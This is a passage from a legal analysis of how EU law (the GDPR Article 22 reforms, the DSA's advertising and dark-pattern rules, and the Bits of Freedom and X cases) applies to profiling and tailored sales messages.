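|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | People have "the right not to be subject to" the decision unless an exception applies | The decision "may be based solely on automated processing", but only where an exception applies | Keeps the right |
| Contract exception | The decision must be "necessary" for the contract | The same, "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means" | Keeps the current wording, but recital 38 says that a decision can be necessary even if a human could take it |
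| Law and explicit consent | Both are exceptions | No change | No change |
| Safeguards and special categories | Human intervention, a chance to state one's view and contest the decision; limits on sensitive data | No change of substance | No change of substance |

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and published it as document ST 14756/26. The April draft is only a guide to that position on Article 22, because the text changed between April and October. In April, for example, the Presidency had dropped a special rule on using personal data for AI, but the Council approved a version of that rule in October, according to *AI*, a protest by the Austrian privacy group noyb.

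#### From a right to a list of permitted cases

The Commission's new opening would keep the ban, so it changes less than it appears to. A company could still make the decision "only where" an exception applied. The new wording is also clearer in one respect, since nobody could argue that a person has to object before the ban applies.

In SCHUFA, the CJEU supported its broad reading of "decision" by pointing to Article 22's purpose of protecting individuals from the particular risks of automated processing. That purpose would remain if Article 22 became a list of things companies may do, but a court might protect individuals less under such a list than under a right that belongs to them. The April draft avoids this problem by keeping the right.

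#### "Necessary" even if a human could decide

The change to the contract exception could have more effect. The Commission argues that it would provide legal certainty. Businesses that support the change see it as a guard against over-broad readings of Article 22, and they have a point. A human could, in principle, make almost any decision that software makes. If that alone meant the software wasn't necessary, companies could hardly ever use the exception.

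But WP251 doesn't go that far, since it accepts that a company with tens of thousands of job applications may need software to sift them. It compares the automated decision with other effective, less intrusive ways of reaching the same goal. The Commission's wording would make it easier to leave the option of a human decision out of that comparison, so a bank with 20 loan applications a week could automate them as freely as one with 20,000.

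EDRi (2026) objects to this change, warning that automation could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, while human intervention becomes a formality. Wider automation is plausible, because the change would remove one of the few reasons to keep people in the process. Whether human intervention becomes a formality depends more on enforcement, since all three texts in the table keep the right to it.

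How much the change would help a company that uses software to persuade depends on what the software decides:

- **A loan.** The lender has to assess the borrower before agreeing to lend. A customer could no longer argue that the assessment was unnecessary just because an employee could have made it.
- **A personalised price.** The shop has to set some price, and it would no longer matter that a person could have set it. The shop would still have to explain why the contract required a different price for each customer.
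- **An urgency message.** The marketplace can sell the headphones without anyone, human or software, choosing a message to put pressure on the buyer. The change makes no difference.

The Council of the EU's later draft of 22 June 2026, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adds a condition in recital 38. If several automated methods work equally well, the company should use the least intrusive one. This could matter for prices or loans, where a company might get the same result with less personal data. But the recital leaves out the comparison with a human decision.

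Moving the point about human decisions into a recital weakens it somewhat. A recital can't override the article, but courts use recitals to interpret unclear words, and this one directly addresses "necessary". Supporters of reform dislike this use of recitals in general. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on a law and economics blog, complains that the Council "trims the statute, fattens the recitals" and so leaves more power with the regulators whose strict readings made reform necessary. On Article 22, regulators would have less freedom than this suggests, because the recital is too explicit for them to ignore easily.

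The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on the whole proposal on 11 February 2026. The Presidency took the opinion into account in its April draft, but in its note it attributes the softer version of Article 22 to requests from several member states.

#### Access requests and the right to an explanation

Another part of the omnibus could affect Article 22 indirectly. People usually get an explanation through an access request, and the Commission wants to give companies more grounds to refuse these requests or charge for them. EDRi fears that a company could refuse a request because the person's aim wasn't purely data protection. That would be a serious obstacle for someone like an Uber driver, who may want the explanation mainly to recover lost income.

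The Council of the EU's June draft is narrower. It applies to people who abuse the right of access, for example by provoking a refusal in order to demand compensation, and the company has to show reasonable grounds for treating a request as excessive. It should not affect a shopper who just wants to know why the app keeps showing "only 2 left".

#### Where the negotiations stand

Parliament has not yet adopted its position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June 2026, which the committees and then the full Parliament can still change. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), the report largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier draft proposed.

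Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position and that Parliament expects to settle its own in February. The two institutions will begin negotiating only after that. In March 2026 the EU's heads of government called for agreement on all such simplification packages by the end of the year, but this one will miss that deadline. Until the new law takes effect, companies have to comply with the current Article 22.

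## Limits on profiling users to choose ads and feeds

Most sales messages probably affect people too little to fall under Article 22, but the sender must still justify its use of personal data, because the GDPR regulates every such use, however small its effect. The DSA adds two bans on targeted advertising and gives users some control over their feeds.

### Finding a legal ground

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal grounds for processing personal data, and a company needs at least one. Advertisers have mainly relied on three: the processing is necessary for a contract with the person, the company has a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not override, or the person consented. Contract and legitimate interest are more convenient for a company than consent because it doesn't have to ask people for permission to process their data.

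In July 2023, the CJEU made both much harder to use for personalised advertising in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21). Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had found in 2019 that Meta collected data about people's activity outside Facebook and merged it with other data for personalised advertising without consent, according to Fieldfisher's *The CJEU's judgement in Meta Platforms Inc v Bundekartellamt*. The authority treated this as a breach of data protection law and an abuse of Meta's dominant position.

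The Court held that the contract ground covers only processing that is "objectively indispensable" for the main subject matter of the contract. The EU Fundamental Rights Agency's page *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023) reproduces the full wording. A social network can connect people without personalised adverts. The Court doubted that even personalised content was necessary, so its reasoning also affects feeds. In January 2025 it was just as strict with a French railway company that made online customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame", because a company can sell a ticket without knowing the buyer's title. The headphones marketplace would fail this test for the same reason it would fail Article 22's contract exception.

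Legitimate interest is more flexible, but the company must tell users what its interest is, use only the data strictly necessary for it, and show that users' interests don't outweigh its own. Lewis Silkin's *The end of consent-less tracking by online platforms in the EU?* notes that direct marketing can be a legitimate interest. In weighing Meta's interests against those of Facebook's users, however, the Court considered that users could not reasonably expect personalised advertising without their consent, even on a free service, which William Fry's *AdTech Update* also covers. The very large amount of data involved also counted against Meta.

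Unlike Facebook, the headphones app uses only what people do inside the app. This matters because the ruling describes data from a company's other services and from outside websites and apps. Truth on the Market's *The CJEU’s Decision in Meta’s Competition Case* (2023) argues that the Court did not expressly say the same about data a platform collects on its own pages. This is a fair reading, but the point about users' expectations doesn't obviously depend on where the data came from. In October 2023 the EDPB ordered a ban on Meta's use of either ground for behavioural advertising, including advertising based on data from Meta's own services.

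A shop that suggests a case to someone who has just bought a phone can reasonably claim a legitimate interest, since most customers expect this. Few would expect the shop to show them more low-stock warnings because they pay in instalments. Legitimate interest could therefore support the first use of the purchase history but not the second.

That leaves consent as the legal basis for most personalised advertising on large platforms. The Court held that people can validly consent even when the company is dominant, but that dominance is an important factor in whether they were free to refuse, and the company must prove that they were. If users refuse, the judgment allows the network to offer them an equivalent service, for an appropriate fee if necessary. According to *EUCJ judgement* (Radel-Cormann, 2024), under Facebook's terms since November 2023, users who choose the free service over a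 subscription effectively consent to the use of their data for advertising. Whether someone is free to refuse when refusing costs money remains in dispute.

Under the ePrivacy Directive, an older EU law on electronic communications, a company may also need consent to read information from a user's phone, whether for adverts or recommendations. In October 2026, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined the retailer Fnac €7 million because its app, which about 37,400 people used each day, kept sending data after users had refused (Rijo, 2026, *CNIL fines Fnac €7m after its app tracked users who refused consent*).

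Companies can also wear people down by repeatedly asking for consent. The Council's position on the Digital Omnibus would make a site wait four months after a refusal before asking again, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026).

### Objecting to direct marketing

Article 21 of the GDPR gives people an absolute right to object to direct marketing, including related profiling. They don't have to give a reason, and the company can't weigh the objection against its own interests. The company must tell people about this right, clearly and separately from other information, no later than its first communication with them.

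If someone shopping for headphones objects under Article 21, the app can no longer use how she sorts products and pays to choose a sales message for her. It can still show her the message it shows everyone, and Article 21 does not prevent that message from being "only 2 left". Her objection also does little for other people who shop as she does, because the software has already learned from her purchases how to treat them.

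Ordering friends' posts in a feed is not direct marketing, so the absolute right to object doesn't cover it. If the platform relies on legitimate interest, a user can object for reasons based on their own situation, but the platform may continue if it has compelling grounds. If the platform relies on consent, the user can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting.

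The ePrivacy Directive normally requires companies to get consent before sending marketing emails. However, a company may email people who have already bought from it to advertise its own similar products, provided they can easily opt out. Taylor Wessing's *European Court of Justice backs the Advocate General* (2025) explains that opening a free account can count as a purchase when the price of the paid version covers the cost of the free one. This lets more companies send marketing emails without prior consent, until the recipient objects.

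### Sensitive data that nobody asked for

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special categories of data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In *Bundeskartellamt*, the CJEU held that a social network processes sensitive data when it links an account to visits to websites or apps related to a sensitive subject, if those data can reveal something sensitive about anyone. Visiting such a site doesn't make the information public, and clicking a "Like" button there does so only if the user has knowingly chosen to show such clicks to everybody.

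The Norwegian data protection authority fined Xandr, an advertising company owned by Microsoft, €8.5 million after a complaint filed in 2020, according to noyb's *Privacy win*. The case concerned data from Grindr, a dating app used mainly by gay and bisexual men. Just having a Grindr account can suggest someone's sexual orientation.

The law is less clear when the software relies on a pattern that only hints at something sensitive. For example, a marketplace's software might learn to hold back offers from Friday evening to Saturday evening for users who never open the app then. Many of them may be observant Jews, though nobody at the company has considered this. If a weak hint were enough to trigger Article 9, almost any detailed record of someone's behaviour would be sensitive. Requiring an explicit label, however, would let companies avoid the article by never naming the groups their software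 treats differently. The ruling covers data that allow sensitive information to be revealed, but it sets no threshold for how reliable the inference must be.

### How much data a company may use

The GDPR's principle of data minimisation limits companies to the personal data necessary for their purpose, even when users consent. The CJEU applied this principle to advertising in *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21) on 4 October 2024. Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner who founded noyb, had objected to Facebook's use of data about him, including data related to his sexual orientation.

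The Austrian court asked whether a platform may use all the personal data it holds for targeted advertising, with no limit on the data's age or type. In *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), available on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, the CJEU held that it may not, whether the data come from the platform or from elsewhere. The Court also called unlimited storage for this purpose "a disproportionate interference" with users' rights, in a passage quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

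Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The Court held that this did not permit Facebook to use other data about his orientation, such as data from outside websites and apps, to personalise his adverts.

The judgment sets no maximum period and no list of permitted data. A company could work out a limit by experiment. If the marketplace's software predicts purchases almost as well from three months of data as from six years, it is hard to argue that the older data are necessary.

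But this limit does very little to protect the headphones users. The app may have collected the two facts it needs about each of them only minutes before, and the rest is a pattern it learned from thousands of earlier customers. Even if the app deletes a user's entire history, it can treat that user the same way as soon as they next sort by price.

### Two bans on targeted advertising

The DSA bans two kinds of targeted advertising even when the user consents. Article 26(3) prohibits online platforms from showing adverts based on profiling that uses special categories of data. Article 28(2) prohibits them from showing adverts based on profiling with a user's personal data when they are aware "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. A health app that qualifies as a platform might lawfully hold data about someone's diabetes with their explicit consent, but it could not use those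 data to choose their adverts.

The ban on profiling minors depends on what the platform knows about a user's age, and Article 28(3) does not require the platform to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor. This avoids making every user hand over an identity document, but it also means the ban covers fewer users when a platform knows less about their ages.

Both bans cover only adverts, which the DSA defines as information that a platform displays in return for payment "specifically for promoting that information". A headphone listing is an advert if the seller pays the marketplace to move it up the page, but an "only 2 left" message that the marketplace adds on its own initiative, because it earns a commission on each sale, probably isn't. Neither ban covers how platforms rank unpaid posts, so a platform may still profile a 15-year-old to choose which videos to show next,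 subject to its general duty in Article 28(1) to protect minors. Both bans apply only to platforms, although one proposal would extend them to all traders.

Financial hardship is not a special category, so Article 26(3) does not stop a lender from paying to reach people whom software has identified as short of money. Article 26(1) requires each advert to show who is behind it and give access to the main criteria used to choose its recipients. If the software identified those people from hundreds of small signals, the stated criteria may be as vague as "your activity on our service".

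### Explaining the feed and offering an alternative

Article 27 requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. They must state which criteria matter most and why. The marketplace might write that it ranks offers by how likely the user is to buy, based mainly on searches, past purchases and payment methods. That could be accurate, but users would not learn from it that paying in instalments leads to urgency messages. Such a description covers the system in general, whereas the explanation the CJEU required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* covers what happened to one person.

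If a platform offers several versions of a recommender system, Article 27(3) requires it to let users select and change their preferred one at any time. The control must be directly and easily accessible from the part of the interface where the ranking takes place. Article 38 requires only very large platforms to include a version without profiling, such as a chronological feed.

The profiled feed can remain the default, so these rules depend on users finding the alternative and keeping it.

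### *Bits of Freedom v Meta*

Facebook and Instagram have offered chronological feeds since March 2022. But a user who closed and reopened the app got the profiled feed again, according to *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), a summary of a claim against Meta by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom. The group also complained that users had to go back to the profiled feed to reach their direct messages, and that every new comment section opened in profiled order even if the user had just switched the previous one to chronological.

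In April 2025, the group and other organisations complained to the regulator, Ireland's Digital Services Coordinator, as Golunova (2025) describes in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*. Talks with Meta failed in August, and in September the group asked the Amsterdam District Court for an urgent order before the Dutch general election of 29 October.

The court ruled on 2 October 2025. It examined each screen separately to decide whether users could reach the feed without profiling directly and easily. CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose*, from a civil society project, sets out the results:

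| Screen | Instagram | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Home | iPhone app and website passed; Android app failed because the logo hid the switch | Failed: users had to go through a menu |
| Comments | Passed | Passed |
| Reels (short videos) | Failed: the switch was hidden or appeared only after a swipe | Failed: no feed without profiling existed, and a search page was no substitute |

The failures breached Articles 27(3) and 38. The court also found that the resetting breached Article 25, the DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces. It reasoned that someone who switches to the chronological feed has made a deliberate choice, and that merely opening another part of the app is not a choice to undo it. The court said that having to choose again each time leads to "choice fatigue" and interferes with users' autonomy.

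Meta argued that any order should end with the election, less than four weeks away, and that it would need at least six to twelve months to make the changes. Fabbri (2026) observes in *Ineffective by design* that these arguments are hard to reconcile. If the court had accepted both, the order would have expired before Meta had to do anything.

The court instead gave Meta two weeks to keep Dutch users' choices when they move around or reopen the app, and to make the feed without profiling easy for them to reach on the screens that had failed. Each day of non-compliance would cost Meta €100,000, up to a total of €5 million. The court refused to order labels such as "Profiled" on screens or fuller disclosure of how the feeds work. It did not decide whether the missing functions in the chronological feed were themselves manipulative, because Bits of Freedom had attached no claim to that complaint,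 as DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025) points out.

Voters did not get the new controls before the election. The day before the vote, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) suspended the order until 31 December. It accepted that the changes affected the core of both systems and that a temporary fix would carry greater risks and save little time. Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026 but left about 4% of users on the old interface until at least mid-March. If the same share applied to Facebook's 9.9 million Dutch users, almost 400,000 of them were affected.

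On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. At €100,000 a day from 1 January, Meta would have reached the old maximum on 19 February, and further delay would have added no penalty. The court rejected one argument from Bits of Freedom, that the small "v" beside "For you" on Instagram was too obscure, because it thought users would recognise it as the sign for a menu.

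The appeal judgment gives limited support to this reading of the DSA because the judges dealt mainly with urgency and penalties. Before the hearing, Meta withdrew its challenge to the finding that it had broken the Act and said it would contest that in full proceedings. Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. In an answer to parliament published by Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government denies that the ruling creates a stricter national standard and notes that the CJEU has the final word on the DSA.

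By August 2026 Meta seemed to be complying with every order, according to Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026). The group found this hard to check because Meta often shows different users two versions of an interface to see which works better, so a missing switch could be a breach, a fault or an experiment. The two sides still disagree about whether Meta met the deadline.

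The order covers only the Netherlands, but the reasoning could apply to smaller companies elsewhere. DLA Piper concludes that any platform that offers a choice of recommender systems should now keep the user's choice until the user changes it. If the headphones marketplace let people switch off personalised ranking, it could not quietly switch the ranking back on at their next visit. Fabbri notes that it is an open question whether many people would use such a switch, and how much Article 38 achieves depends a good deal on the answer.

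### Political advertising

Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It allows online political adverts to be targeted with personal data only under three conditions:

- the company responsible for the data collected them from the person concerned
- that person gave explicit consent to their use for political advertising, separately from any other consent
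- the targeting involves no profiling with special categories of data, such as political opinions

The regulation also bans targeting people who are at least a year below voting age. The conditions apply both when a party picks its audience and when the platform's software uses personal data to find the people most likely to respond. The conditions do not cover newsletters and similar messages that parties send to members or subscribers using only subscription data.

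Political targeting could break the GDPR even before these rules applied. In 2023, noyb complained about German parties' targeted adverts in the 2021 federal election, and it says Berlin's data protection authority has since found such targeting by major parties illegal. That finding came long after the election, and the new regulation won't help much either if regulators take as long to enforce it.

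Google and Meta stopped carrying political adverts in the EU before the consent rules took full effect, without waiting to see how regulators would interpret them. Google announced its withdrawal in November 2024, and Meta followed in July 2025, calling the requirements unworkable. This removed a large amount of targeted political advertising, but it also deprived small parties and campaign groups of a cheap way to reach voters.

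Parties can still post on Facebook and Instagram for free, and recommender systems still determine who sees those posts. This ranking generally needs no separate political consent, because the regulation covers advertising. A party that learns which posts these systems rank highly can therefore reach a selected audience, though it has less control over who is in it.

### Tailoring within a single session

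These rules work best when a company builds a lasting profile from data about someone's past, but software can also react to what a person is doing now. An app might detect that someone has scrolled quickly for 40 minutes after midnight, returned three times to the same pair of headphones and stopped reading reviews. It could then offer a discount that expires in ten minutes, and delete the data when the session ends.

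The app is still processing personal data if it can link the behaviour to an account or device, and predicting how the user will react is profiling. The company needs a legal ground, and users can object to such marketing. But the app stores almost nothing, so its use of data looks modest. To object, a user would have to realise what the app was doing during those few minutes.

Mood is also hard to classify. Depression is a health condition, so data that reveal it fall under Article 9 of the GDPR and Article 26(3) of the DSA. Being sad or tired for an evening isn't a health condition in the ordinary sense. The software may not distinguish between the two, because it only has to predict whether a comforting message or a discount will work at that moment.

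A similar question arises under Article 38, which requires very large platforms to offer a feed without profiling. A feed that ignores everything a user did before today but reorders the videos after each swipe would probably still involve profiling, because the GDPR's definition sets no minimum period. The platform might reply that it is only responding to what the user asks for, as a search engine responds to a query. The Amsterdam court didn't need to decide this, because a chronological feed doesn't react to swipes.

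Some tailoring needs no profile. A lender can place an advert next to an article about coping with debt, where most people who see it will have some reason to be reading about the subject. The Council's draft of the Digital Omnibus would make such contextual advertising somewhat easier. It would let sites measure the adverts' performance without consent, as long as they use no profiling or data from past visits (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council text lists 6 cookie purposes that would need no consent*). Contextual adverts are better for readers' privacy than profiled ones, but the loans advertised may be just as expensive.

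## The Digital Services Act's ban on manipulative interfaces

Article 25(1) of the DSA prohibits platforms from acting to "design, organise or operate" their interfaces in a way that "deceives or manipulates" users, or that "otherwise materially distorts or impairs" their ability to make free and informed decisions. The ban applies regardless of what data a platform uses, because an interface can mislead users even if the platform keeps no profile of them. Its effect depends mostly on how broadly courts interpret Article 25(2), which exempts practices covered by the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive.

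### Which companies and which software

The ban applies only to online platforms. A retailer that sells its own stock isn't one just because it publishes customer reviews, provided the reviews are a minor feature of the shop. Article 19 exempts micro and small enterprises, which have fewer than 50 employees and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. A platform that outgrows these limits has another 12 months before Article 25 applies, unless the Commission has designated it as very large. A start-up could therefore build its business on manipulative designs without breaking Article 25, though the GDPR and consumer law would still apply.

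EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* defines an online interface as any software, including a website or part of one and mobile apps. This clearly includes the product pages in the headphones app, and probably the notifications the app sends to a user's phone. An email is harder to classify because the user reads it in someone else's software. If the marketplace sent "only 2 left" by email, a court would have to decide whether choosing that text was part of operating the app.

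### Deceiving, manipulating and distorting

The DSA does not define "deceives", "manipulates" or "materially distorts or impairs". Deceiving people means leading them to believe something false, for instance by displaying "only 2 left" when 200 are in stock. Manipulation can work without a false statement, through pressure, guilt or approaching people at a weak moment. "Materially distorts or impairs" covers designs that neither deceive nor manipulate, such as placing the option to refuse four menus deep, which makes refusing much harder than accepting.

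The word "materially" appears only beside distortion and impairment, so the article, read literally, would prohibit any deception, even one that affects nobody's decision. But the word "otherwise" suggests a narrower ban, because it treats deception and manipulation as two ways of distorting decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), against the social network X, leaves this open. The Commission found that X deceived its users and that this materially distorted their decisions, so it didn't have to say whether deception alone would have been enough.

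The Commission also accepted that Article 25(1) does not place a general burden on design elements "of minor relevance" to how a service works and how people use it. A company could use this to defend a slight exaggeration in one message, but the defence would be weaker if its software showed the same exaggeration to the same people for months.

### Intent, harm and proof

A platform can break Article 25 without meaning to. Recital 67 describes dark patterns as practices that impair people's choices "either on purpose or in effect". The owner of the headphones app therefore can't escape the ban by pointing out that the bandit algorithm, rather than an employee, selected which users to pressure. Intent matters more for the penalty, because the Commission can fine a very large platform only if the breach was intentional or negligent.

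Article 25(1) protects people's ability to decide, so a regulator has to prove only that the interface impairs this ability, not that anyone lost money. X argued that the Commission should have tested whether average EU users were at risk of being misled. The Commission replied that compulsory consumer testing would be a disproportionate burden in a straightforward case. It borrowed a principle from consumer law, under which authorities may judge for themselves how an average consumer would typically react. It added that the evidence required depends on the case, which suggests that proving a case against a subtler design would take more evidence.

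The average user is a poor benchmark for tailored messages because an average can hide a large effect on one group. In the headphones example, replacing the plain offer with "only 2 left" raises the share of users who buy from 4% to 9% among those short of money, but only from 5.6% to 5.8% among all users. Article 25(1) refers to "the recipients of their service" and doesn't mention an average, so a regulator is free to look at the group that the message affects. The regulator would need the company's own data to find that group.

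### The examples in Article 25(3) and Recital 67

Article 25(3) names three practices on which the Commission may issue guidelines: giving some choices more prominence than others when asking for a decision, asking again after the user has chosen, and making it harder to leave a service than to join it. It doesn't ban any of them outright, so a regulator still has to show that a particular design meets the test in Article 25(1).

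The Commission had not issued any such guidelines when it fined X. In a master's thesis at Maastricht University, Herbiet (2025) lists the ban's reliance on future guidance and its partial overlap with the GDPR among the main limits on its effectiveness.

Recital 67 adds default settings that are very hard to change, and choices that take more time or effort than the alternatives. It also mentions "exploitative design choices" that steer people towards actions that benefit the platform but may not be in their interests. The headphones app does something close to this to users who are short of money.

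Taken literally, the recital's statement that platforms should not be allowed to "nudge" users is too broad, because the word normally includes harmless things like a sensible default or a highlighted button. But the article itself requires a material effect on people's decisions. The recital also allows platforms to offer users additional services, and says that lawful advertising is not in itself a dark pattern.

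### Whether the ban reaches the wording of a message

Most of these examples concern layout and controls, and Recital 67 refers to the "structure, design or functionalities" of an interface, so a platform could argue that the words of a message are content and fall outside the ban. X made a related objection, that the Commission was stretching Article 25 to cover "textual and visual signifiers" that only affect what users think, even when nobody is asking them to decide anything.

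The Commission rejected this. Its case rested partly on text, such as the statement "This account is verified", and it asked X, among other changes, to stop making such statements about accounts it hasn't reliably checked. The ban therefore covers a platform's own words, at least when they are a permanent part of the interface.

Guidance on the GDPR takes a similar approach. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2022 on Deceptive design patterns in social media platform interfaces* (2023) distinguish patterns that work through content, including the wording and context of sentences, from those that work through display and navigation. They also describe "emotional steering", in which words or images make users feel so good, or so guilty or afraid, that they share more data than they otherwise would.

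Excluding wording from the ban would be artificial, as some Snapchat notifications show. The DSA Observatory's *Investigation* reports that Snapchat sends notifications that look like messages from a friend when the friend has only posted something new. The layout is that of an ordinary notification, so any deception lies in what the user takes the text to mean. The *Investigation* describes the practice as a possible breach of Article 25.

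The X decision concerned a fixed label that every user could see. It is less clear how Article 25 applies to a sentence that a language model writes once, for one person. The word "operate" is broad enough to include running software that composes such sentences, and it would be odd if a company could avoid the ban by generating misleading text separately for each user. Text written by an outside seller is different, because the platform only displays it.

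### What "covered by" means in Article 25(2)

There are at least three ways to read the exception.

On the widest reading, the GDPR or the Directive covers any practice it applies to, even one it permits. This fits the wording of Article 25(2), which says "covered by" and not "prohibited by". It also means that platforms don't have to satisfy two authorities with different standards for the same screen. But it would leave very little of the ban, because almost everything people do while logged in to a platform involves personal data, and the Directive applies to most dealings between companies and consumers. Most of the guidelines the Commission could issue under Article 25(3) would then concern practices outside the ban. One of that paragraph's own examples is cancelling a paid subscription, which is a consumer matter. The legislature probably did not intend Article 25(2) to leave Article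 25(3) with so little effect.

On the narrowest reading, the GDPR or the Directive covers a practice only if it forbids that practice. Article 25 would then apply to manipulative practices that neither law forbids. This reading protects users best, but it could make the DSA prohibit designs that the Directive deliberately allows. The Commission would also have to decide whether a design broke the GDPR before it knew whether Article 25 applied, although independent national authorities are responsible for enforcing the GDPR.

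The third reading looks at which decision the design influences. The EDPB (2025) takes this approach to the GDPR in its draft Guidelines 3/2025, asking whether the platform is processing personal data and whether the behaviour the design influences relates to that processing. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran illustrates the test with a low-stock message and a request for an email address. Pressure to hand over an email address meets both parts of the test, but pressure to buy the last pair of headphones does not meet the second part, because it relates to a purchase rather than the user's data.

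The exception doesn't make any practice legal, and EDRi (2025) told the EDPB that most of the deceptive patterns in question are "generally unlawful" under the GDPR. If so, the exception mainly determines which authority takes the case. For a very large platform, this could be the Commission under the DSA, a data protection authority under the GDPR or a consumer authority under the Directive.

### Testing the three readings

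The table shows which law would deal with each practice.

| Practice | Covered if the other law applies | Covered only if the other law forbids it | Covered according to the decision influenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie banner with a large "Accept" button and a hidden way to refuse | GDPR | GDPR if the consent is invalid, otherwise DSA | GDPR |
| False countdown to the end of a sale | Directive | Directive | Directive |
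| Confusing setting for who can see a profile | GDPR | GDPR if it breaks that law, otherwise DSA | GDPR |
| Confusing setting for videos that play automatically | Probably GDPR, because the platform stores the choice | DSA, unless another law forbids it | Probably DSA |
| True "only 2 left" message, sent to users short of money | Directive | Directive if the practice is unfair, otherwise DSA | Directive |

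The false countdown is an easy case because the Directive already bans false claims that an offer is about to end. It is therefore illegal under all three readings, without any need for Article 25.

The ePrivacy Directive requires cookie banners to ask before information is read from someone's phone. Article 25(2) doesn't mention that directive, so a regulator could argue that the DSA still applies to this step. But the banner usually also asks for consent to use personal data, and the ePrivacy Directive uses the GDPR's standard of consent, so applying the DSA to one part of the banner and the GDPR to the other would achieve little.

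Whether the DSA applies to the account setting depends on what the setting controls. If it determines whether strangers can see someone's photographs, the decision is about personal data. If it determines whether the next video plays automatically, the user is mainly deciding how to spend their time, and the DSA more plausibly applies.

The last row matters most for tailored persuasion. The marketplace uses personal data to choose the urgency message, but the message influences a purchase, so on the EDPB's test the GDPR doesn't displace Article 25. Osborne Clarke reads a bare scarcity prompt as a matter for the DSA. That is right as far as the GDPR is concerned, but the exception also excludes practices covered by the Directive, which normally include sales messages to consumers. Unless courts adopt the narrowest reading of the exception, Article 25 will rarely apply to such messages. It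 could apply if the customer were a call centre buying 50 headsets, since the Directive protects only consumers.

The reading based on which decision the interface influences seems the best of the three, because it leaves Article 25 a meaningful scope and lets each authority recognise its own cases. However, it causes a difficulty for the Dutch case *Bits of Freedom v Meta*. The Amsterdam court found that resetting people's choice of feed broke Article 25, which Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil rights group, had already relied on in a complaint against Meta. But someone who chooses a feed without profiling is making a decision about personal data, so on a strict application of the EDPB's test, Meta could argue that the GDPR covers the practice and that the DSA's ban never applied.

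The boundary with consumer law is also unclear. In its guidance on the Directive, the Commission treats continuing to scroll through a feed as a "transactional decision", the kind the Directive protects. If that is right, consumer law rather than the DSA may govern both the video setting and Snapchat's notifications. The Commission benefits from reading the Directive broadly when it applies consumer law and more narrowly when it applies the DSA, but it can't easily maintain both readings.

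### The decision against X

The Commission's first decision that a company had broken the DSA dealt with the blue checkmark on X, formerly Twitter. The Commission didn't publish the decision, but the US House Judiciary Committee released a redacted version at the end of January 2026 (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*).

#### What users could learn from the checkmark

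Twitter introduced the checkmark in 2009 to deal with people impersonating celebrities. Well-known users could apply for it, and for 13 years the company confirmed their identity before granting it.

In November 2022, under its new owner Elon Musk, Twitter began giving its blue checkmark to anyone who paid $7.99 a month. Accounts impersonating Donald Trump, LeBron James and the drug company Eli Lilly appeared at once, and the company paused the scheme after two days. It relaunched it in December with more conditions, including a confirmed phone number. It later added an optional check of identity documents.

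The checkmark's appearance hardly changed. Anyone who clicked on it read "This account is verified". If the company had checked the person's documents, the text was "This account has been ID verified", and only "ID" indicated the check. A screenshot in the decision shows a verified account with the handle EcomDonaldDuck.

#### The evidence of deception

The Commission argued that X had kept the look of the old system while removing the checks that gave it meaning. It drew on several kinds of evidence:

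- **Time spent on checks.** From X's own figures on staff and applications, the Commission calculated that employees spent at most 53 to 79 seconds on each account.
- **What users believed.** In a survey by Xiao and colleagues, more than half of respondents wrongly thought that the checkmark still required proof of identity.
- **What X knew.** Employees had warned before the launch that the change could confuse people. In a risk assessment of August 2023, X acknowledged that some users might wrongly assume that it had verified subscribers' identities. It told the Commission that it had done no research or testing on how users understood the checkmark.
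- **Where the explanation was.** To find out what the checkmark meant, a user had to click three times and open a separate help page.
- **What X gained.** Subscriptions brought in money, and the Commission considered that the checkmark's old reputation helped to sell them.

X also ranked subscribers' replies higher without telling readers that subscribers had paid for the higher ranking. The Commission treated this as part of the same deception, because readers could think that a reply appeared near the top on its merits. Article 25 can therefore apply to a ranking algorithm when the interface misleads users about how the algorithm works.

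Most of this evidence was available to anyone, and Fabbri points out that outside researchers could in principle have reached the same results. He also notes that the Commission itself called the breaches "self-explanatory". One screenshot could show what X was doing because everyone saw the same checkmark. Fabbri adds that harder cases, such as proving that a feed is addictive, may need tools that the Commission didn't use here. Tailored messages may also need such tools, because a screenshot of "only 2 left" doesn't show who else received the message or why.

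#### X's defence

X raised ten objections to the findings on Article 25. Besides the argument about the meaning of "decision", the most important were these.

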